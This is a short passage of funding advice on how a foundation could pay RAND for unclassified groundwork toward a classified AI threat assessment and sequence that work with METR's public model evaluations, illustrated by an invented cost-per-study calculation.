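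The foundation can't buy the classified assessment. It can pay RAND to do unclassified groundwork, such as estimating what an attack would cost, and to brief agencies that might want the classified assessment. An interested agency can then commission it through one of RAND's FFRDCs, within the limit on staff-years. The agency pays for that work, and the foundation will probably never read it.

As an invented example, if groundwork at RAND costs $2 million and has a 40 percent chance of leading to a classified study, a foundation would spend an average of $5 million per study. A new group would first have to find an agency to sponsor its clearance. If that cut its chance of success to 10 percent, the average would rise to $20 million. But one founder with the right contacts could raise the chance to 50 percent, which would bring the average down to $4 million, slightly less than RAND's.

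The foundation should pay for the public evaluation first, because RAND's cleared analysts can use METR's results in a classified study, while METR's staff can't use anything in that study to improve their tests. The foundation should also hold back part of the $10 million until a specific official has asked for the threat assessment. If nobody does, RAND can publish its groundwork, and the foundation can spend the rest on a second evaluator to check METR's results.
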